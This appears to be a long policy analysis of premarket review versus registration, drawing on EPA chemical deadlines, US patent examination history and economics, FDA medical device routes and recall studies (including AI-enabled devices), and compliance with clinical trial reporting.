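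Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala and Hansen (2026) write in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Congress could still renew the fees before the new members take over, but will probably not make larger changes by then. EPA has sped up its work without a new law. The American Chemistry Council says that from the third quarter of fiscal 2025 the agency cleared more low-volume chemicals and shortened its median review times, but that larger-volume chemicals remain stuck.

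### What a missed deadline does

The 90-day limit has survived since 1976, but the 2016 reversal turned it from a restraint on EPA into something closer to a target.

The reversal also changed which mistakes people notice. The industry can count every late review and take the total to Congress. Under default clearance, nobody could easily count the harmful chemicals that EPA had let through, because the tests that would have identified them were missing. A backlog is therefore likely to create more political pressure than poor clearances, even if the clearances do more harm.

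Each rule needs a different safeguard. Default clearance is risky unless applicants must supply real data with the filing and the authority can act on suspicion alone. If the law requires an affirmative determination, the authority needs enough staff to keep up with the filings, or the backlog becomes a barrier the legislature never chose. A legislature that sets a deadline, whether for chemicals or for AI models, should therefore first decide what happens if the authority misses it, and then how long it should be.

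## What examination adds to patents, and what courts can repair later

Congress changed its mind twice about how to grant patents, long before it reversed the rule for new chemicals. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. An office can examine whether the invention is new before granting a patent, or it can grant one to anyone who files the correct papers and leave the courts to cancel bad patents if somebody sues.

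### Registration and fraud in the early United States

The Patent Act of 1790 let any two of three officials (the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general) grant a patent if they thought an invention "sufficiently useful and important", and they could refuse one that was not new. In 1793 Congress replaced this board with a much lighter procedure. The State Department, which then issued the patents, concluded that the new law gave it no power to refuse one for lack of novelty or usefulness, so anyone who paid the fee and filed papers in the right form received a patent.

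Senator John Ruggles of Maine described the results in *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239* (1836). Some people copied a patented machine on display in the Patent Office's model room, changed it slightly and applied for their own patent in the room next door. They then sold the rights by state, county or township to buyers who could not check them. Ruggles's committee estimated that people paid several hundred thousand dollars a year for void patents, many of them obtained by fraud.

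Some people patented things that had long been in public use and threatened to sue the users. Most users paid, partly because the patent carried the seal of the United States, which suggested official backing. France later addressed this problem by making patentees add the words "without government guarantee". Honest inventors had to sue copyists in distant courts or give up their rights. Even good patents lost value, because the public could not tell them from bad ones.

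The *Patent Act of 1836* set up a Patent Office under a commissioner and restored examination. According to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* (Nov 1837, pages 326-328), examiners could reject an application for something old, trifling or contrary to the laws of nature, but not because they thought the invention worthless.

Annual patent grants had risen from an average of 91 in the first decade of the century to 776 in 1835, but they fell to about 430 in 1837 and stayed between roughly 400 and 520 until 1840. Examiners probably turned away many copies, but the financial panic of 1837 must also have discouraged inventors. Ruggles was arguing for his own bill and did not count the void patents. The American experience is therefore good evidence of how people can abuse a right that nobody checks, but it does not measure how much examination helped.

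### What examiners do

A patent application ends with a list of claims, numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. An examiner searches the prior art, meaning everything already public, and compares it with each claim. A claim fails for lack of novelty if the same thing is already in the prior art. It fails for lack of an inventive step, which American law calls obviousness, if a skilled person in the field would have found the advance obvious. The examiner objects in writing, and the applicant argues or narrows the claims, often several times.

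*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) reports that American examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each application, from eight hours in some fields to 32 in others. Applicants wait much longer because their applications spend most of the time in a queue. The Patent Office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that in February the average application waited 22.2 months for a first response and took 27.9 months in all.

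Examination changes most applications. *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* (Matcham and Schankerman, 2023) used software to measure how closely the wording of about 20 million claims matched that of earlier patents. Applicants routinely ask for more than they have invented, so about 80 percent of claims were too close to earlier ones when filed. Matcham's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* reports that the share was about 7 percent among granted claims. Nearly one in five granted patents still contained at least one such claim.

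Examiners also make the opposite mistake. In *How well does patent screening work*, a podcast about the same research, Phillips and Schankerman (2026) say that about a third of the applications inventors abandoned contained at least one valid claim. These losses attract less attention than absurd patents do, because nobody can point to an invention that its owner gave up trying to protect.

### DABUS and the South African register

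An office that only registers patents does none of this work. South Africa has such an office, and in July 2021 it granted a patent that names an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. Stephen Thaler, the American computer scientist who built DABUS, had applied in many countries to patent a food container and a flashing emergency light that he said the system had invented. The American, British and European offices, which all examine patents, refused his applications. The UK Supreme Court upheld the British refusal in December 2023.

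The office granted the South African patent after finding the papers in order. No South African official or court had decided that an AI system can be an inventor, though news reports described the patent as the first official recognition of an AI inventor.

The case is weaker evidence for examination than it seems. The other patent offices refused the applications because their laws require a human inventor, not because the container or the light was old. An official can apply that rule by reading the inventor's name on the form, so South Africa could have caught the problem without examining the invention. A formal check can enforce a substantive rule when the filing plainly shows whether the rule is met, but it cannot establish that an invention is new.

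### Lemley's case for limited examination

Mark Lemley, a law professor, accepts that the American patent office issues many bad patents. Courts invalidated 46 percent of the patents litigated to a final judgment on validity. He argues that the office should not try much harder, because hardly any patents matter. By his estimate, owners sue over at most 2 percent of patents and license or litigate only about 5 percent. Nearly two thirds lapse early because the owner stops paying the fees. He calls the office "rationally ignorant" because finding out which patents are valid would cost more than it is worth.

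Lemley estimated what it would cost to give examiners 36 hours per application instead of 18. At the time, inventors filed about 275,000 applications a year and received about 150,000 patents. He put the average cost at $20,000 for a new application and $5,000 for one that continued an earlier filing, or $4.33 billion in total. He assumed that doubling the examiners' time would raise the cost of each application by half, because applicants would also pay their lawyers to answer more objections. He also assumed that applications and patents would each fall by 10 percent. The total would then rise by $1.52 billion, to $5.85 billion.

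Companies spent about $2.1 billion a year on patent lawsuits and $524 million on negotiating licences. If there were 10 percent fewer patents, they would save $262 million, about a sixth of the extra cost of longer examination. Lemley then made an assumption far more favourable to his critics, that longer examination would remove the 46 percent of patents that courts found invalid. The saving rose to $1.21 billion, still less than the extra cost. He concluded that society should spend its money on careful decisions about the few patents that end up in dispute.

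The main weakness is that his estimate of the savings includes legal and licensing costs but leaves out the higher prices that buyers pay because of a bad patent and the products that competitors decide not to make. He also had to guess how many patents a longer examination would stop.

### Kieff's case for registering patents

Scott Kieff, another law professor, went further. His *Law and Economics of Present Patent-Obtaining Rules* (2003) describes a system in which the patent office would register patents without examining them. The office would publish every application online, as the SEC does with company filings, and charge perhaps $1,000 to discourage junk applications. American courts presume that a granted patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence to overturn it. Kieff would abolish or weaken that presumption, since no examiner would have reviewed the patent.

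Kieff's main argument is that competitors are better placed than examiners to find evidence that an invention is old. The best evidence is often in a competitor's files or a forgotten product, where an examiner is unlikely to find it. A competitor facing a demand for money knows where to look and has a strong reason to look. By then, both sides also know whether the patent is worth fighting over. Kieff recognised that the balance of costs depended on evidence he did not have.

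His proposal would fix one fault of the 1793 system, because a registered patent would no longer carry the authority of a government decision. But it would still depend on competitors being willing to sue. *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), a blog post, quotes the economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Robert Merges, who warned that patent owners often have far more reason to fight than challengers do. A competitor who defeats a patent frees the whole industry to use the invention but pays the legal bill alone.

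### What happens when examiners have less time

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman replaced one of Lemley's guesses with data. American examiners get fewer hours per application each time they rise a grade on the federal pay scale, and the study followed individual examiners through a series of these promotions. Comparing each examiner with themselves removes fixed differences between people, such as a lenient temperament. Examiners also gain experience over a career, but gradually, whereas their hours per application drop at each promotion.

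After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that, in data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29 percent higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. The study also found that the extra patents were of below-average quality. This matters because a lower grant rate is not an improvement in itself, since busy examiners might just be less fussy.

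In Lemley's figures, a fall of 19 points would mean about a third fewer patents. This would save roughly $900 million on lawsuits and licences, much more than his $262 million but still less than the extra cost of $1.52 billion. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman redid the whole calculation in a later article, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), and found that more examination time would probably pay for itself. That conclusion must rest on new estimates of the other costs as well as on the number of patents stopped.

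Examiners' decisions depend on their motivation and the rules they work under, as well as on time. Matcham reports that examiners would grant invalid patents four times as often if they did not care about getting decisions right. American rules also favour persistent applicants, who can pay to reopen an application after a "final" rejection as many times as they like. In Matcham and Schankerman's model, limiting the number of rounds would greatly reduce invalid patents, though some inventors with good claims would give up. An authority that must approve a product can face the same pressure if applicants can keep returning until a tired reviewer agrees.

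### Why perfect courts would miss most weak patents

Lemley and Kieff both rely on courts to correct the patent office's mistakes. In *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, Schankerman and Schuett (2020) model how well that could work if courts never made an error.

In the model, some inventions cost so much that nobody would develop them without the prospect of a patent. Others would be profitable anyway, so patents on them, called weak patents, raise prices without benefiting society. Only the inventor knows which kind an invention is. The patent office approves every invention of the first kind and rejects some of the second. The owner of a granted patent then offers a competitor a licence, and the competitor can accept it or challenge the patent in court.

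Suppose a lawsuit costs each side $1 million. If a patent can cost a competitor at most $500,000, the competitor would lose money by challenging it, even if the challenge were certain to succeed. Most patents would cost a competitor less than a lawsuit would.

Now suppose the patent could cost the competitor $3 million. An owner who knows the patent is weak can ask for just $1 million, and the competitor will accept because winning in court would cost as much. The public still suffers, because the owner can set a high royalty on each unit sold, which keeps prices up, and pay the competitor a lump sum to agree to it.

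A bolder owner of a weak patent may ask for the full $3 million, as the owner of a deserving patent would. The competitor can't tell the two apart, so suing is worthwhile only if the chance that the patent is weak is at least one in three. If competitors challenged every expensive licence, owners of weak patents would stop asking for so much. Every challenge would then fail, because only deserving patents would carry the high price, and competitors would stop suing. Owners of weak patents could then safely overcharge again. In equilibrium, some of these owners ask for the full price and competitors challenge only some of the expensive licences. With the numbers used here, and leaving aside any profit from higher prices, competitors would challenge half of them.

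The same reasoning explains why the threat of a lawsuit can't keep all weak applications out. If it did, every patent would be sound, nobody would have a reason to sue, and the threat would disappear.

A high filing fee cannot replace examination either. Ford (2016) points out in *The Patent Spiral* that examination improves patents partly by being expensive, since few people will spend $30,000 on a patent worth less than that to them. But in Schankerman and Schuett's model, a patent is worth the same to the owner of a weak invention as to a deserving inventor, who also has to recover a larger development cost. Any fee high enough to stop the weak applications would therefore stop the deserving ones first. A fee works better when combined with examination, because the owner of a weak invention then risks paying it for nothing.

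Schankerman and Schuett then fitted the model to American data, including the shares of applications granted (71 percent), patents that led to a lawsuit (1.7 percent) and challenged patents that courts upheld (58 percent). They estimated that 60 percent of applications were for inventions that did not need a patent. The patent office caught 48 percent of these, so about 44 percent of granted patents were weak. Only 17 percent of the weak patents were valuable enough for anyone to consider a challenge, and the owners of two thirds of those avoided one by offering a cheap licence. A competitor might therefore take fewer than six in a hundred weak patents to court.

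The model also estimates how other policies would change total welfare, defined as the value of inventions minus the costs of developing, examining and litigating them, and minus the harm from higher prices.

| Policy | Weak applications the office catches | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Registration only, with perfect courts | None | −5.2% |
| Current system | 48% | Baseline |
| More examination, paid for by moving fees to the time of filing | 55% | +0.8% |
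| Best mix of examination and fees | 82% | +3% |

Registration did worse in the model than having no patents, even with perfect courts. This is a strong result against Kieff's proposal, which did not require courts to be perfect. Doubling the patent office's spending on each application would achieve roughly half the gain from the best mix.

These estimates are less certain than they look. The model had as many unknowns as data points, so its good fit doesn't test it, although some of its predictions did match outside evidence. It assumes that examiners never reject a deserving invention, but research on abandoned applications suggests that they often turn away valid claims, so the model probably overstates the benefits of examination. It also defines a weak patent by whether the inventor needed the incentive, which no examiner can observe directly. This definition is partly why its 44 percent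 figure is so much higher than Matcham's 7 percent, which measures closeness to earlier claims. The explanation of why competitors don't challenge weak patents is more convincing than any single percentage.

Amazon's patent on buying with one click shows how a doubtful patent can survive. The patent office granted it in 1999, and Amazon sued the bookseller Barnes & Noble. An appeals court found substantial questions about the patent's validity and lifted an order against the bookseller. But Barnes & Noble took a licence to settle the case, and the patent ran its full term without a court deciding whether it was valid.

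In 2011 Congress created a cheaper way to challenge patents, through a board inside the Patent Office. Schankerman and Schuett estimated that this raised welfare by 0.8 percent. In March 2025 the director's office took over deciding which challenges may go ahead, one of several changes that made patents harder to challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Squires Teases Guidance, Training on Patent Challenge Screening* (2026). The Patent Office also proposed rules to limit repeated challenges, according to IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* (2025). A government that relies on later correction has to keep it available, and owners of existing rights will lobby to restrict it.

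### Examination on demand in Australia

Australia tried a compromise that seems to answer Lemley's objection. From 2001 it offered an "innovation patent", which lasted up to eight years and could contain no more than five claims. The patent office granted it after checking formalities, but the owner could not enforce it until an examiner had certified it. Anyone, including the owner, could request examination at any time. The office could therefore save its effort for the patents people cared about.

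The Australian government wanted innovation patents to give small firms quick, cheap protection for modest inventions. In 2015, IP Australia, the patent office, found that about three quarters of the small firms and private inventors who used the system filed once and never again. Most of them never obtained an enforceable right. In 2016, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended abolishing the system. It was also concerned that larger firms were using innovation patents strategically, for example by filing new ones aimed at a rival's product during a dispute. Patent attorneys defended the system as useful to small business, but Parliament voted in 2020 to close it, and the office stopped accepting new applications in August 2021.

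The unexamined patents did harm even before their owners could sue. A competitor who found one had to guess whether it would survive examination, pay to have it examined, or avoid the technology. The owner could wait to ask for certification until it would hurt a rival most.

It is hard to say how far examination on demand was to blame, because innovation patents also had to meet a lower standard than ordinary patents, which required an inventive step. They needed only to differ from earlier products in a way that made a substantial contribution to how the invention worked, and the courts interpreted this test generously. In a leading case they upheld claims to flexible steel roadside posts that were only a small advance on earlier ones. A low standard would have produced doubtful patents even if examiners had checked every application before grant. The evidence that small firms gained little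 is stronger, because it comes from counts of what they did with their patents.

### Bad patents and dangerous products

Patent examiners don't ask whether an invention is safe, and a patent does not give its owner permission to sell anything. The harm from a bad patent is mostly financial, and it begins when the owner demands money or a competitor stays out of the market. A court can end the harm by cancelling the patent, though competitors may never recover what they spent or the sales they lost.

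A dangerous product can injure people before anyone disputes its legal status. Cancelling its registration will not undo a cancer or a birth defect, and a government cannot recall an AI model with open weights after people have downloaded it. Lemley's argument for waiting works for patents because an unused patent does almost no harm and a demand for money reveals which patents matter, whereas the first warning about a dangerous product may be an injury.

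The typical victim of a bad patent is also unusually able to challenge it, being a rival company with lawyers, technical knowledge and money at stake, yet most weak patents are never corrected. People exposed to a harmful chemical often do not know what made them ill, and each may have too little at stake to sue. Later correction is therefore likely to work less well for dangerous products than for patents, unless a public authority looks for harm and has the power to act on it.

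## How medical device law sorts products between listing and review

Unlike a bad patent, a faulty medical device can injure someone on its first day of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated 264,670 devices in 2025, according to a summary of its *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, too many to examine them all closely. US law therefore sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, go on sale without review. FDA compares most Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, with a product already on the market. Makers of Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, generally have to prove with clinical evidence that the devices are safe and effective.

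### From listing to premarket approval

| Track | What the company files | What FDA judges | Average time to a decision | Authorised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing only | Its sites and the devices it handles there | Nothing about the device | No review | None needed |
| 510(k) clearance | A comparison with an earlier device | Whether the two are "substantially equivalent" | 128 to 159 days | 3,238 |
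| De Novo | Evidence on a new kind of device | Whether general or special rules can make it reasonably safe and effective | 230 to 292 days | 27 |
| Premarket approval | Clinical and manufacturing evidence | Whether the device is reasonably safe and effective | 320 days | 41 |

The times come from FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). They cover applications received in fiscal 2024 and include the time companies took to answer questions. The ranges for 510(k) and De Novo span the averages of several of FDA's eight device offices, and the figure for premarket approval leaves out the few cases that went to an outside advisory panel. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted the authorisations by searching FDA's databases. By its count, 510(k) clearances made up 98 percent of authorisations through the three review routes.

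Companies on every track must register. They register each site every year and usually also list their devices, according to FDA's *Who Must Register, List and Pay the Fee*. The fee for fiscal 2026 was $11,423, and on 30 June FDA had 28,317 active registrations, more than half of them foreign. A US company can register up to 30 days after it puts a device on the market, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a professional guide. For a device that needs no review, registering this late is closer to notification than to the registration Europe requires for chemicals. If a device needs clearance or approval, the company must get it before putting the device on the market.

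If a company fails to register or to list its device, the device is legally "misbranded", which is an offence (FDLI 2021). By registering, a company shows FDA nothing about the quality of its product, though some sellers advertise themselves as "FDA registered".

By a long-used estimate, about 47 percent of devices are in Class I, and 95 percent of those are exempt from review. The exempt devices include bedpans and manual stethoscopes, and their makers must still follow general rules, such as those on labelling. FDA can also change which devices are exempt. In June 2026 it announced that it intended to exempt some devices it had never classified.

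The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, is officially called "premarket notification", but a company cannot sell its device until FDA finds it substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Companies often do this with laboratory tests instead of a clinical trial.

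FDA aims to decide 95 percent of 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. Four offices accepted 1,700 applications in fiscal 2024. FDA cleared 1,383 of them and found 83 not equivalent. Companies withdrew or abandoned most of the rest, so the number of refusals understates how many devices the review stopped. FDA met its 90-day goal for applications from that year but missed its target for total time, including that waiting time, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

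The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. It is much harder to pass. In the five offices with complete figures for fiscal 2024, FDA granted 22 of 52 requests. After FDA grants a request, other companies can cite that device as a predicate, so one full review can lead to many lighter ones.

Premarket approval requires clinical testing and inspections. On average, FDA spent 171 days on each application in fiscal 2024, and companies spent 149 days responding to the agency. Companies file supplements to change an approved device. FDA approved 2,210 supplements and 41 original applications in 2025, so most of its approvals for high-risk devices were for changes to devices it had already approved.

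### How small differences add up

Under the 510(k) process, FDA compares each device with its predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. If reviewers accept a small difference each time, the tenth device in a chain can differ from the first by up to nine times that amount.

The surgical meshes of Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, are an example. Ethicon sold a plastic mesh called Prolene for repairing hernias before the device law of 1976. Devices already on sale by then could stay on the market and serve as predicates. FDA cleared a softer version of Prolene in 2000. In 2002 it cleared the softer mesh, under the name Gynemesh, to support the pelvic organs of women with prolapse. In 2008 it cleared Prolift, a kit containing the same mesh, cut to shape, and tools for placing it through the vagina.

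Prolene and Gynemesh were sheets of similar plastic, and Gynemesh and Prolift treated the same condition with the same mesh. But surgeons placed Prolift in a different part of the body from an abdominal wall patch and used a different operation, so decades of experience with hernias could not establish that it was safe. FDA moved mesh for vaginal prolapse repair into Class III in 2016. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown that it was reasonably safe and effective.

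*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced many such chains and found eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two of these, including Ethicon's Mersilene with 183, were on sale before 1976, and FDA's website had no information about their safety or efficacy. Six others lacked the public summary that the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but included neither the results nor any clinical data. FDA may have had more evidence in private files that surgeons could not check.

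*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a study of a surgical robot, points out that a finding of equivalence supports only the claim that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous or useless, the new device may be too.

### Why most recalls involve lightly reviewed devices

In a recall, a company removes a product or corrects it, sometimes with new software or a new label. FDA's most serious category covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. (FDA calls these Class I recalls, although Class I *devices* are the least risky.)

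*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined all 113 recalls that FDA put on its high-risk list from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices (71 percent) had come through the 510(k) process, 21 had premarket approval and eight were exempt from review. The study concluded that the process needed reform, and critics of 510(k) have often cited the 71 percent figure.

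That figure is a share of recalls. Calculating a recall *rate* also requires the number of devices that reached the market by each route, and far more came through 510(k). Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) supplied those numbers in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. They took every device that FDA cleared through 510(k) or approved through an original premarket application from 2008 to 2017, and followed it to the end of 2019.

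| Measure | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97% | 3% |
| Devices with at least one recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a most serious recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The 510(k) devices made up 99 percent of all devices in the study but 97 percent of recalled devices, so a 510(k) device was less likely to be recalled than an approved one. If the mix of devices was similar in Zuckerman's period, approved devices also appear to have had more than their share of the serious recalls in her figures.

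This doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices more dangerous, because FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices and watches them more closely afterwards. Dubin and colleagues also counted an approved device once, however many supplements had changed it, but counted a significantly changed 510(k) device as a new one. In earlier research the median number of supplements ranged from 6.5 to 50 per device, which gave each approved device many more chances of a recall. Schmitt (2023) reported in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* on research that linked supplements to about a 30 percent higher risk of recall.

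A fairer test compares devices within one route. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, identified 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a recall of the most serious kind between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they found, 44 percent had relied on a predicate that also had a serious recall, which current rules allow. Devices whose predicates had serious recalls were 6.4 times as likely as a matched group to have a serious recall later (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

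Some types of device may be more prone to faults than others, and matching may not have fully removed that difference. A company may also have fixed the fault before anyone copied the device. Even so, a sixfold difference is large enough that FDA should ask an applicant how its device avoids the fault that led to the predicate's recall.

Clinical evidence does not prevent all failures either. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 193 devices with premarket approval. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 35 percent had faced a serious recall by July 2025, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. Trials this short will often miss faults that appear after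 years of use or affect few patients. Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls, although devices tested without a comparison group had more of the most serious recalls.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices now on the market, more than three quarters of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Nearly all such devices come through 510(k), often with little clinical evidence. In two studies, researchers examined whether devices without such evidence had more recalls.

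*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, and the most common cause was measurement or diagnostic errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance date and medical specialty.

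Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The rate was 7.8 percent for devices with no clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one, but the gap shrank after they adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6 to 16.8 percent and 1.2 to 12.7 percent, largely overlap.

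Hardware may explain part of the raw difference. Products that combined software with a physical device accounted for 29 of the 43 recalls, though most of the devices were software alone. The two studies drew on the same FDA list, so they are not independent confirmations. Missing clinical evidence plausibly raises the risk of a recall, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### The Institute of Medicine's criticism

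FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) process. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), argued that the process could not assure safety, because it compared new devices with older ones, most of which FDA had never assessed for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing 510(k) with a new system that would review devices before and after sale. Public Citizen, a consumer group, described the proposal as a call to scrap the process that cleared at least 95 percent of moderate- and high-risk devices.

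FDA replied that the 510(k) process should stay but that the agency was open to ideas for improving it. AdvaMed, a device makers' trade association, objected that the institute wanted to replace a working system with one that nobody had specified or tried. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, AdvaMed had already answered Zuckerman's study by citing other reports that found 510(k) devices had a good safety record.

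The low rate of serious recalls supports the industry's claim that most of these devices cause no known serious problem, but it does not address the institute's objection, which was about what FDA had established when it cleared them. Many are probably safe because they are simple and familiar, and the process is least reliable for complex, unfamiliar devices. The institute offered no finished alternative, which weakened its case, and Congress kept the 510(k) process.

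### What listing contributes after sale

Listing is more useful once something goes wrong, because FDA can look up who makes a device and where to inspect the factory. The *Establishment Registration & Device Listing* database is public, and FDA's website links to separate databases of clearances, recalls and adverse events. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, while doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. These reports can lead to recalls, which companies usually start themselves. Companies began between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

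The reports are often incomplete or inaccurate. Of the 43 recalled AI-enabled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching report in the US database or safety notice from the 18 European countries the study covered. The researchers had to search by company and product name, so they may have missed some matches. They began with 909 European notices and had 179 left after removing irrelevant and duplicate ones.

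A common identifier would make this much easier. FDA requires most devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code for the model that usually also gives the batch or serial number. Hospitals can use the code to find everyone with a recalled implant, and researchers can use it to count failures against the number of devices in use, but only if hospitals record it for each patient. Mooghali and colleagues want health systems to use the codes this way.

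### Self-declaration and private certifiers in Europe

The European Union has no equivalent of the FDA for medical devices. Makers of most low-risk devices declare for themselves that their products comply with the law. Makers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company designated by a national authority and paid by the maker. Expert panels review these bodies' assessments of some new high-risk devices. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* (2026) reports that the panels disagreed with most of the assessments on which they published opinions.

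A proposed reform would let makers rely more on data from similar devices, which would bring Europe closer to the 510(k) process. It would also make it easier to prove a device's safety using only non-clinical evidence, such as computer simulations, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026).

Europe has also been slow to build a common register. The EU's 2017 device law provided for EUDAMED, a database with six parts. In November 2025 the European Commission confirmed that four of them worked, which made their use compulsory from 28 May 2026. These four cover companies, devices and their identifiers, certificates, and market surveillance by national authorities. The parts for clinical investigations and serious incident reports were not ready, so companies had to list their devices in EUDAMED before it could record the harm those devices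 caused.

### Change plans for AI-enabled devices

A company may want to retrain an AI-enabled device on new data every few months. Normally, it must file a new 510(k) application or a supplement before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

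Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in images from two makes of scanner. The plan might let the company retrain it for a third make, provided the new version detects at least 90 percent of strokes in a fixed set of images and does no worse on the original scanners. If the new version fails, the company may not release it under the plan. The company needs a new application if it wants the program to look for tumours as well.

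FDA judges the test in advance and relies on the company to run it honestly, though the agency can inspect the records later. This approach is easier to apply to a device with one narrow task and a known right answer than to software with many uses, because the company must predict both the changes and how they could go wrong.

Congress also limited how far these changes can spread through chains of equivalence. A later applicant may cite as a predicate only the version that FDA reviewed, not one the company has since changed under its plan.

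## Whether registers are complete, accurate and used

Registers of devices, chemicals and patents are kept in the hope that someone will use the record later. Researchers can test this by checking whether people file, whether the filings are accurate, whether anyone reads them, and whether anyone acts on what readers find. Losses at each step compound. If 80 percent of companies file, 80 percent of their filings are accurate, readers check half of those, and officials act on half of the problems that readers find, the register leads to action in only 16 percent of the cases that call for it.

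### Missing clinical trial results

Researchers have often left results unpublished when they found that a drug did not work, which makes the drug look better than it is. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, opened in 2000 partly to prevent this. A 2007 law requires certain trials of drugs and devices to be registered. The sponsor, usually the company or university that started the trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The register's staff review the results for quality, but they do not judge the treatment itself.

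For a decade, companies and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered, so nobody could say with confidence who was breaking it. A regulation that took effect in 2017 based coverage on particular fields in the register. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, could therefore download the whole register and apply the rules by computer. On 16 September 2019 the register contained 316,342 trials, of which 4,209 were covered and due to report results.

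Sponsors had reported results for 41 percent of these trials on time and 64 percent overall, leaving 1,523 with no results. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and almost twelve times as high for the most experienced sponsors as for the least experienced. The US government did worst, reporting 31 percent of its trials on time. Much of the problem therefore seems to be a lack of staff and routine, though this does little to excuse a government department.

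When sponsors do report results, these are often more complete than the matching journal articles, according to earlier research that DeVito and colleagues cite. Sponsors are also responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that leaves an out-of-date completion date in the register can break the law by appearing to be late.

The number of entries without results is a poor measure of compliance, because the law does not require results for most registered studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* counted more than 500,000 registered studies in July 2024, most of them outside the reporting law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the universities had 1,468 trials with overdue results in October 2020. It identified only four that US law required them to report,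 but the true number was probably higher because a court ruling that year had extended the requirement to older trials.

### Warnings without fines

The FDA, which enforces the reporting law, first sends the sponsor a private warning. If that fails, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance and, after 30 days, fine the sponsor about $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have produced more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. The agency had told them the year before that it preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

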